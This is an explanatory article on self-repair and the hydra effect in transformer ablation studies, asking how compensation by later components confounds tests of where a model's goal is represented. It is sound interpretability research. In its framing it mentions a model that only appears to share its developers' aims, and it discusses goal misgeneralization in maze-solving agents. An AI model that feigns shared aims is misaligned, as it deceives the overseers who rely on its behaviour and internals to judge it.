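# Self-repair and the hydra effect in ablation tests of where a model's goal is located

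## What is an ablation test of a goal circuit supposed to show?

Self-repair is a change in the later parts of a neural network that offsets some of the damage when researchers disable an earlier part. It happens within a single run of the network, without retraining. In its best-known form, the hydra effect, disabling one attention layer of a language model causes a later one to contribute more to the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one.

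Self-repair and the hydra effect complicate ablation, a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers ablate part of a network by overwriting that part's output during a run, then see what changes. They use ablation to check claims about what each part does. Some of these claims are that a particular set of parts represents the model's goal, meaning what it is trying to bring about, and steers its behaviour towards that goal.

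Researchers look at a model's internals because its behaviour can be misleading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Claims about internals can also mislead, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regret in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* how often the field has mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They argue that a description of what part of a model does needs to predict something, such as the result of ablating that part.

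### From text to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run, the model takes the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The model needs one run for each new token it writes.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

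Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP layer handles one token's stream at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. A "component" is any part whose output a researcher can alter separately: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a single direction in the vector space.

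After the last layer the model normalizes the stream, which means dividing the vector by a measure of its own size, and multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how this last step splits into parts. Leaving out some constants, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot w_t$$

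where $c_i$ is what component $i$ added to the stream, $w_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the normalizing divisor. The initial token vector counts as one of the components. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the logit is a plain sum with one term per component. In reality $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so an ablation shifts it a little.

### Circuits, goals and capabilities

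A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. A goal circuit supposedly represents what the model is trying to bring about and steers its behaviour accordingly. A localization hypothesis is the claim that a given circuit performs a given function or represents a given goal.

What counts as having a goal is less settled. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and explicitly says that this requires no internal representation of the goal. This definition is convenient for studying behaviour, but it doesn't specify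 anything inside the model for an ablation test to locate.

A localization hypothesis needs a fuller definition of a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) look for an internal state that forms before the action starts, lasts throughout it, and allows the same end to be reached by different means. In their experiments, a model writes code for several sub-tasks in order. The state might represent "check whether a word is a palindrome" in both Python and C++.

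A goal also differs from the capabilities needed to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes networks trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. One network was trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues recorded this network's activations with and without the cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The network could still find its way through the maze, but it often passed the cheese by.

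Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This agent also failed to reach its targets, but the failure was one of capability and gives no reason to infer that it had lost its goal. A successful ablation of a goal circuit should instead look like the maze case.

Even the maze result is somewhat ambiguous. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often amounts to preventing the network from detecting cheese at that spot. A network that cannot detect the cheese takes the same path through the maze as one that has stopped pursuing it.

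### The test as an inference

If circuit C carries goal G, then ablating C should stop the behaviour directed at G and leave the model's other abilities intact. The experimenter ablates C to check whether this happens.

If ablating C stops the goal-directed behaviour and everything else carries on, the hypothesis has passed a real test. If everything stops, the experimenter has learned little, because C may hold some general capability or the ablation may have wrecked the network. If the goal-directed behaviour carries on, the prediction has failed.

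The first half corresponds to what the circuits literature calls necessity. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit strictly as necessary if ablating it removes the target behaviour from the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead uses a statistical criterion, partial necessity, which requires that removing the circuit do significantly more harm than removing a random one. This comparison is useful because deleting enough of any network will hurt it. But removing a circuit that reads the maze walls would also do far more harm than removing a random one, so a goal test must measure the model's other abilities as well.

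Necessity is also different from sufficiency. A circuit is sufficient if it can sustain the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. It can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when the network contains two copies of the same mechanism.

### What replaces the circuit's output

A component always outputs something, so an experimenter who wants to disable it has to choose a replacement output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps what is constant across inputs and removes what is specific to the current one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input. That value occurs naturally, but the result depends on which input is drawn, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

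The choice of replacement affects the result a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement feeds later layers false or incoherent information. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They ran the comparison on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task in which it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resample ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation. None of these methods leaves any information about the input in the component, so the excess damage must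 be spoofing.

In a goal test, a behaviour can therefore stop for the wrong reason, or continue for the wrong reason if the ablation removed less than the experimenter thought. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. An ablation's position on the scale depends on the data, and experimenters usually don't check it.

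Resample ablation also can't detect components that carry only information the two inputs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking an activation from a prompt about the capital of Italy and putting it into a prompt about the capital of France. The swap can reveal which components determine the country, but not which ones carry the fact that the answer is a city, since both prompts share that fact. By the same logic, a replacement from an input on which the model has the same goal leaves the goal unchanged, so the replacement has to come from an input on which the model has a different goal.

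### Direct effect and total effect

An ablation can change the output by two routes. The component's own term drops out of the sum, and later components, which now receive a different stream, may change their terms. Let $Y(x)$ be the logit of interest on input $x$, let $a$ be the normal output of component A and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement, and write $\text{do}(\cdot)$ for an intervention. The total effect lets everything after A respond:

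$$TE = Y(x \mid \text{do}(A=\tilde{a})) - Y(x)$$

The direct effect holds all other components, $M$, at the values $m(x)$ that they had in the intact run:

$$DE = Y(x \mid \text{do}(A=\tilde{a},\, M=m(x))) - Y(x)$$

Suppose a model has only three components: head A, a later head B, and an MLP layer after both. The invented numbers below are each component's contribution to the correct token's logit under zero ablation of A, with the normalizing divisor held fixed.

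| Run | Head A | Head B | MLP layer | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | |
| A ablated, B and MLP held fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| A ablated, B and MLP suffer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| A ablated, B compensates | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

The direct effect is −2.0 regardless of how B and the MLP layer would respond. The total effect is −2.7 if they rely on A's output, and −0.8 if B makes up for the loss.

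Before anyone had measured the two losses, the −2.7 case seemed normal. Removing A eliminates its direct contribution to the logit, and may also disrupt later components that depend on A's output. If every later component either ignores that output or uses it to raise the same logit, the total loss cannot be smaller than the direct loss. McGrath and colleagues expected this, but found that in a 7-billion-parameter model the total loss was smaller than the direct loss for most layers and prompts.

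The gap between the two effects measures self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the last row of the table it is 1.2, the amount by which B's contribution grew. In the row above it is −0.7. Rushing and Nanda would call a negative value downstream breakage if the ablated head had been helping.

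Direct effect is a poor baseline for ablating a goal circuit. As McGrath and colleagues point out, components at the end of a circuit have large direct effects, while those further back work mainly through other components. A circuit that steers behaviour is presumably further back, so its direct effect on any one logit could be close to zero even if the whole behaviour depends on it. In that case, the direct effect doesn't predict how much of the behaviour should be lost, and the experimenter has nothing to compare the measured drop to.

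### Self-repair and relearning

In self-repair, head B in the table contributes more because its input has changed. The network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, so if the experimenter had restored A on the next run, B's contribution would have returned to 0.5.

A damaged network can also recover through relearning, in which further training changes the weights until the lost behaviour returns. This is a different subject, because an ablation test concerns the network as it stands, and new mechanisms that appear after more training do not show where the old one was. Relearning is relevant to what a network could readily become, which is close to what Shah and colleagues mean by a capability. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to perform the task well.

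Self-repair is slightly harder to identify during text generation, because generating text takes many runs of the model. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that a language model does not carry a goal forward from token to token but recomputes it each time from the prompt and the text so far. If so, after an ablation at a single token, the model could recover the goal at the next token without self-repair. In their own tests, they continued the intervention while the model generated text.

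In a 64-layer coding model, Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next sub-goal. When they cut these heads off from the task description and the code, the model still wrote the next sub-task about as well as before. When they did the same to a broader set of 250 heads, performance fell sharply.

Taken at face value, the first result counts against the hypothesis that the sub-goal depends on those 122 heads. But a defender can reply that the heads do carry the sub-goal in the intact model and that others took over once they were cut off. In that case, the error lies in the auxiliary assumption that the rest of the network would not compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this possibility, in which a circuit correctly explains the intact model but is incomplete under the ablation meant to test it. So when a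 behaviour survives the ablation of C, either C never carried the goal or something else took over, and the success rate after the ablation can be the same in both cases.

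## Do language models compensate when a component is removed?

Researchers first saw other components take over from ablated ones in 2022, while checking a circuit for missing parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

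The model's score on each sentence was its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which would make the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

### The name movers and their backups

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed uses 26 of them. In effect, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

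Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working backwards from the logits. They replaced what each head sent to the output with what it would have sent for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their normal values. Three heads stood out, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, which the researchers called negative name movers, lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

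Most functions in the circuit were performed by several heads, so there might have been more name movers than these three. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over the sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar of the sentence intact but removed the information about which name occurred twice. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

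They then measured the direct effects again, with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had contributed little in the intact model were now the main contributors. The researchers picked out eight and named them backup name movers, using an arbitrary cut-off of 2% of the logit difference. Four behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers now lowered the logit difference by less than before, and one of them began to raise it.

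Gong and colleagues measured the same handover in 2026, using zero ablation and sentences from a single template. The table gives each head group's direct contribution to the logit difference, which they call the margin.

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
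| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions do not sum exactly to the margin because MLP layers and other terms also contribute a little. In the intact model, the name movers contribute nearly as much as the whole margin, since everything else roughly cancels out. Ablating them would have left a margin close to zero if nothing else had responded, but the margin fell by only 11%.

The eight backups accounted for just under half of the heads' response. The rest came from the other 133 heads, which on balance had been working against the correct name and now favoured it. These include the negative name movers, so some of the compensation probably comes from heads that stopped opposing the answer. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this opposition is already present in the intact model. They think earlier researchers underestimated it because they mostly looked for components that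 compensate after a deletion. On the IOI task, seven heads followed the law Ahmad and colleagues had proposed for how a head's effect varies with the strength of the main signal, and all seven opposed that signal.

The backup heads were already active before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe one, head 6 in layer 10, that directs 0.29 of its attention to the correct name in the intact model but contributes only 0.07 to the margin. After the ablation, it contributes 0.21. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text, backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on IOI sentences, and they may have a regular function on other text.

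The backups switch on gradually. Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, and the backups' outputs grew at each step, ending 15% larger on average with the name movers fully off. The backups' contribution to the margin roughly tripled over the same range, so the content of their outputs probably changed more than the strength.

Researchers can easily miss the backups if they test only whether a circuit is sufficient for the task. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers, and its logit difference came within about 0.1 of the full model's. Ablating only the backups lowered the margin by just 0.30 in the 2026 measurements. Ablating the name movers and backups together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by ablating each of the eleven heads separately and adding up the losses. About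 half of the margin remained even after the joint ablation.

### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues did not know whether compensation occurred beyond the one task and one small model they had studied. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came across it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 Small, while trying to automate ablation studies. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues had suspected, therefore could not be a general explanation.

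The researchers tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt, averaging over 15 resample ablations each time.

"The Hydra Effect" compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, although they should rise and fall together if both measure a layer's importance. To find out why, the researchers recorded each layer's contribution to the logit in the intact run, ablated one layer, and recorded all the contributions again.

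In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, which is the hydra effect, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the correct token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This is a reduction in what the researchers call erasure, in which a later layer cancels part of what an earlier one has written.

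To measure both responses together, they defined a compensatory effect. Let $d_l$ be what layer $l$ contributes directly to the logit. Then

$$CE = \sum_{l\ \text{after the ablated layer}} \left(d_l^{\text{ablated run}} - d_l^{\text{intact run}}\right)$$

where the sum covers attention and MLP layers alike. In the earlier invented example where head B made up for head A, the compensatory effect equals the self-repair, 1.2.

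McGrath and colleagues calculated this for every layer and every prompt. For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line to predict the compensation after ablation from the layer's direct effect on the prompt. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The more that layer contributed on a prompt, the more later layers made up for its loss. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss later layers made up.

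The slope of the line shows how much of the lost logit later layers restored. For every layer past 13, the slope was below one, so compensation was incomplete. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a middle layer contributed 2 logits to the correct token, ablating it would lower that token's logit by about 0.6.

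The balance between the two kinds of response also changes with depth. When the researchers ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers made up a larger part of the response. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response was much more predictable from the direct effect, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers erasing less. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the hydra effect, but attention layers did little to compensate at this layer. This matters when looking for a backup, because an MLP layer that erases less of a signal is not a second copy of the component that produced it.

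### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed an entire layer at a time. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a large collection of documents for training language models. They used a million tokens for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia family of open models, and fewer for others, including Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next, whereas McGrath and colleagues measured that of the model's preferred token.

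They measured self-repair as defined earlier, by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the ablated head's direct effect. The direct effect usually falls to about zero, because a replacement output from unrelated text rarely contributes to the same token. For the three name movers together, the contribution fell by 2.52 and the margin by 0.28, so self-repair was 2.24, or 89% of what the heads had contributed.

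Self-repair in this sense is slightly broader than the compensatory effect. It is calculated from the change in the final logit, so it also includes changes in the normalizing divisor, which rescale the contributions of components both before and after the ablated head. This is why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which has no attention or MLP layer after it.

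A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. To avoid measuring mostly noise, the researchers averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed some self-repair. The averages therefore describe the tokens where a head matters most to the output, and are weaker evidence about the rest of the text.

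Rushing and Nanda call self-repair imperfect because ablating a repaired head still usually lowers the logit by a small but noticeable amount when averaged over ordinary text. They also call it noisy because that amount varies greatly from head to head and, for a single head, from token to token. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were repaired on average, but the individual tokens were widely scattered around that average. Another head, number 14 in layer 20, had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to how much ablating it lowered the logit. They suggest that the network may repair this head's direct effect almost completely.

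On some tokens, the network overcorrects. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the logit rises by 0.1 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head contributed. An experimenter who saw only the rise would conclude that the head had been hurting the prediction, although its direct contribution was helpful.

Rushing and Nanda found that smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than the whole-layer ablations in the Chinchilla study. They had suspected that the study's correlations were weak because removing a whole layer was too drastic. The smaller ablations did not yield a simple rule either, such as later components restoring 70% of every late head's effect. Percentages are also a poor summary for single heads, because a head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, and dividing by it gives enormous values that dominate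 the average.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports self-repair in OPT models as well as in Pythia and Llama. The amount of self-repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies Rushing and Nanda's measure to one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, over the course of fine-tuning on IOI sentences. The head's self-repair grew steadily until the pattern changed abruptly, so a figure measured in one version of a model may not hold after further training.

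### Where compensation seems weak, and where nobody has measured it

Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though they call this anecdotal and give no numbers. A previous-token head carries information from each token to the next one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

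The 2026 measurements on GPT-2 Small are at least consistent with compensation. When Gong and colleagues ablated the IOI circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, the margin fell by 1.34. Ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31. Ablating the name movers reduced it by only 0.28, even though they are the heads that write the answer.

But a large loss doesn't prove that there was no compensation. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly through the name movers, so their direct effect can't be used to estimate how far the margin would have fallen without compensation. It might have fallen by 1.34 or by much more. The same problem applies to the early layers of the Chinchilla model, which McGrath and colleagues found had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

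All three founding studies measured how far a network restores its output, but not how far it restores the internal information that an ablated component would have passed on. McGrath and colleagues noted that, in their own example, attention layer 20 may have replaced only layer 18's contribution to the logit, or it may also have supplied features that later layers would normally have received from layer 18. They concluded that distinguishing the two would require ablating several components at once. Rushing and Nanda likewise call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation, and are unsure whether the mechanisms they found would apply to other kinds of repair.

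The 70% from the Chinchilla study and the 89% from the IOI task show that compensation happens and can be large. But both figures concern components that write an answer, not components that might determine which answer the model aims for. A goal circuit would presumably work mainly through other components, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a model would recover after losing a goal circuit.

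### What partial repair leaves for ablation to detect

Compensation is usually partial, so McGrath and colleagues expect automated ablation studies to retain some signal. If it were always complete, ablating one component at a time would miss components that have backups. Rushing and Nanda explain that a partial signal may be enough for finding circuits, because researchers only need to decide whether each component belongs to the circuit, and a few components typically matter far more than the others. Suppose one head contributes 2 logits and a hundred others contribute 0.05 each. If the network compensates for 70% of the first head's loss, ablating that head still has an effect of 0.6 logits, twelve times the effect of ablating any of the others without repair.

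This works less well for components near the borderline, particularly if the network compensates for some more than for others. It can also fail on a narrow task, where Rushing and Nanda warn that compensation may be complete or even excessive. The IOI task comes close. Gong and colleagues found unrelated sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the three name movers, a loss of 0.295 against 0.284. A researcher who required that removing a circuit do clearly more harm than removing other sets of the same size could have dismissed the name movers, even though they supply nearly the whole margin in the intact model.

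How much of the ablation's effect remains visible also depends on what the experimenter records. A logit margin of 2.57 means odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a margin of 2.29 means about 10 to 1. This drop is visible in the logits, but an experimenter who recorded only which name the model preferred would have seen little or no change. With all eight backups removed as well, the model still chose correctly on 71% of the prompts. A goal test that records only whether an agent reaches its target is similarly insensitive, so compensation that only partly restores the logits can leave the agent's success rate almost unchanged.

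## What produces the compensation?

Researchers have traced self-repair to several processes. Sometimes a later component takes over the ablated component's work. The logit can also recover without any component taking over, either because a component that had been suppressing it suppresses it less, or because the final normalization scales up what remains.

### Copy suppression

The best-documented process involves head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head on ordinary web text and found that it mostly keeps the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", since words often recur within a text. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

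The researchers checked both steps in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends more to that token than to any other. For 84.7%, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

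Copy suppression can restore a logit without any component taking on a new function. On an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and a negative name mover attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. When an experimenter ablates the name movers, that prediction weakens, so the negative name mover suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total increase in later heads' contributions.

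The backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. When that prediction disappears, they attend to the name more and copy it. In a test of which part of the name movers' output the backups depend on, leaving out the direction that raises the correct name's logit made little difference to most of the backups, so they must be responding mainly to something else that the name movers write.

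One suppressing head can even hide the effect of ablating another. If head 7 has already lowered a token's logit, the other negative name mover, in layer 11, has less to suppress. Ablating head 7 therefore often makes the later head suppress more.

### Normalization

An ablation also changes $\sigma$, the normalizing divisor, which is how even a head in the last layer can show self-repair. Let $r$ be the final stream, $w$ the unembedding column for the correct token, and $\Delta h$ the change in the head's output. A prime marks values after the ablation. Leaving out constants,

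$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot w}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'}$$

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor, is $\Delta DE = \Delta h \cdot w / \sigma$. Substituting this and subtracting the first logit from the second gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derived:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE$$

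If the stream shrinks, $\sigma/\sigma'$ is greater than one. The first term then raises the logit, while the second slightly increases the drop from removing the head. The first effect is usually larger because the logit is much larger than one head's share of it. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and self-repair is 0.19.

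The residual stream tends to shrink under ablation because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens their sum, and an unrelated replacement rarely lengthens it again. Rushing and Nanda measured the LayerNorm divisor when ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

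Normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because normalization had a larger effect than the head's entire direct effect on many tokens, so the researchers capped each token's percentage at 100 before averaging. They add that the 30% could partly mean that normalization outweighs the direct effect on 30% of tokens.

Normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. It can make a weakened preference look stronger, but it can't restore the model's original choice if an ablation has reversed it.

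### Anti-erasure by a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda also examined the late MLP layers that erase part of what attention layers write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 is self-repair, which the researchers call anti-erasure.

Researchers ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it did so less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so an experimenter who measured only whole layers would have missed that the neuron was lowering it.

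A few neurons produce much of this compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, but in over 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The strongest neurons vary from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed a little, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that these changes largely cancel out. An experimenter therefore can't remove anti-erasure by ablating a fixed handful of neurons. Not every repairing neuron is an eraser, since in Llama-7B only the strongest one typically lowered the logit in the intact model.

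### Iterative inference

Another explanation is that several heads can do the same job and the earliest one usually does it. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer reduces its error. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains in the stream without the second, so a later head copies the name.

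Rushing and Nanda offer some preliminary evidence for this. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium back into that head's own input, and the head's contribution shrank in proportion to how much they added, as expected if the output includes a "done" signal. They also fed the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally receive, skipping the layers in between. The backups began to copy names, so both groups probably respond to the same signal to copy a name. A "done" signal would also explain why the backups depend on something in the name movers' output other than the predicted name, although neither team isolated such a signal.

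The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Some heads contribute more, not less, when they receive their own output. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired at all, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a multi-step circuit that later layers could not easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are too basic or too complex for several heads to share. A goal circuit that steers many later components would presumably resemble the S-inhibition heads more than the name movers, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a later component to replace it.

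### A response that exists before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that it does have one, namely that an ablation merely ends opposition already present in the intact model.

One study tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons (the "core") carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

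Instead of deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied its strength, or dose. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, its activation at dose $\lambda$ is

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

This gives the neuron its normal value at $\lambda = 1$, no true-or-false signal at 0, and its partner's value at $-1$. At each dose, the researchers took a later direction $r$, such as another neuron, and swapped its activation for the one it had on the partner statement. The resulting drop in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts is $r$'s contribution, $E_r$. They found that it follows an approximately straight line, which they call an affine law:

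$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A direction with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. A direction with positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay.

For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.40. The neuron therefore lowers the margin by 0.79 logits in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is gone. In a deletion experiment this would look like 0.4 logits of compensation, although the neuron still lowers the margin for the correct verdict. At $\lambda = -1$ its contribution is about zero. Some other counterweights support the correct verdict at $\lambda = -1$, because they oppose the core, which now signals the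 wrong verdict.

Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That ratio is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general, because the researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

The evidence suggests that the response changes gradually with dose. A backup that switches on only after a large loss would stay flat at first and then jump, but lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A quadratic curve predicted them even better, so the evidence for a gradual response is stronger than the evidence for a straight line. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

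Ahmad and colleagues also compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that later units read. Units with a closer match tended to have stronger measured coupling, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that the coupling is built into the weights, though the match predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

On the IOI task, they varied the dose of the two name movers in layer 9 and tested the ten circuit heads in later layers. Five backup name movers, the remaining name mover and the copy-suppression head followed the law. The copy-suppression head's slope was −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two other heads barely responded. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response because it was also reacting to the copy-suppression head. The curve straightened when the researchers also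 set the copy-suppression head's dose.

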